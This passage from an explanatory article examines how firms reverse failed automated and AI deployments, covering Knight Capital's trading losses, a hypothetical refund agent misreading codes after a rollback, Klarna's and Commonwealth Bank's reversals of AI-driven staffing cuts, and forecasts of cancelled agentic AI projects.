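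Disconnecting the whole system from the market would have stopped the losses, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so and no automatic limit to stop the orders. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading opened, but they were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate prices. It fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly how to stop mistaken orders.

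The same risk arises when a firm changes an agent's model or instructions at the same time as other systems. Suppose a firm introduces a new refund code along with a new version of its agent. If the firm then restores the older version, the agent may misread the code and pay people twice. The firm should first stop the agent from making payments, which prevents more wrong payments whatever the cause of the fault, and then decide what to restore. It should also rehearse the whole reversal before launch, including the data and the systems around the agent.

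Neither TSB nor Knight was using an AI agent, and both failures were unusually large. But official investigators examined them in detail, whereas most accounts of failed AI projects come from the firms themselves or their critics.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Public reversals of AI projects have mostly concerned staffing. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

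Klarna kept the assistant, though many reports presented this as a retreat from AI. Later in 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 800 people. Klarna had changed which work it gave to AI and restored a human alternative, instead of returning to its earlier process.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. It said it had not considered all the relevant business factors when it decided the jobs were unnecessary, and it let the affected staff choose whether to stay.

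The bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, but this was not an admission that the bot worked badly. The reversal was also cheap because it came within weeks, when the bank could still offer the same people their jobs. A year later, it would probably have had to recruit and train new staff.

Both companies changed course despite public commitments, so sunk costs do not always prevent a rollback. But two well-known cases can't show how often firms reverse such decisions. Firms have little reason to announce that they have stopped using an agent or that they are keeping a bad one running.

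### Forecasts of cancelled projects

In June 2025, Gartner forecast that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That deadline is a year away, and nobody has published a count of agent projects that would show whether the forecast is correct.

The closest figures cover all AI projects, not just agents. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The similarity to Gartner's figure is a coincidence, since Gartner's is a share of projects rather than companies. The same research found that the average organisation had dropped 46% of its projects between proof of concept and wide use. If agent projects are dropped at a similar rate, Gartner's forecast is quite plausible.

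The survey by Keil and colleagues gives a rough baseline for older software. Firms abandoned, never used or withdrew the system in 32% of escalated projects, compared with 9% of projects that did not escalate. If about 35% of projects escalated, the overall rate would be around 17%. The true rate was probably higher, because the survey left out troubled projects that firms dropped promptly. Even so, a rate above 40% for agents would be high.

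A high cancellation rate could be a good sign, because firms that try many agents in cheap pilots and drop the ones that fail will cancel often and lose little. A low rate could mean that most agents work, or that managers are unwilling to stop the ones that don't. To tell these cases apart, a survey would have to count projects that firms cancelled before deployment separately from agents they withdrew afterwards, and record how long each firm took to act after learning that an agent was failing.
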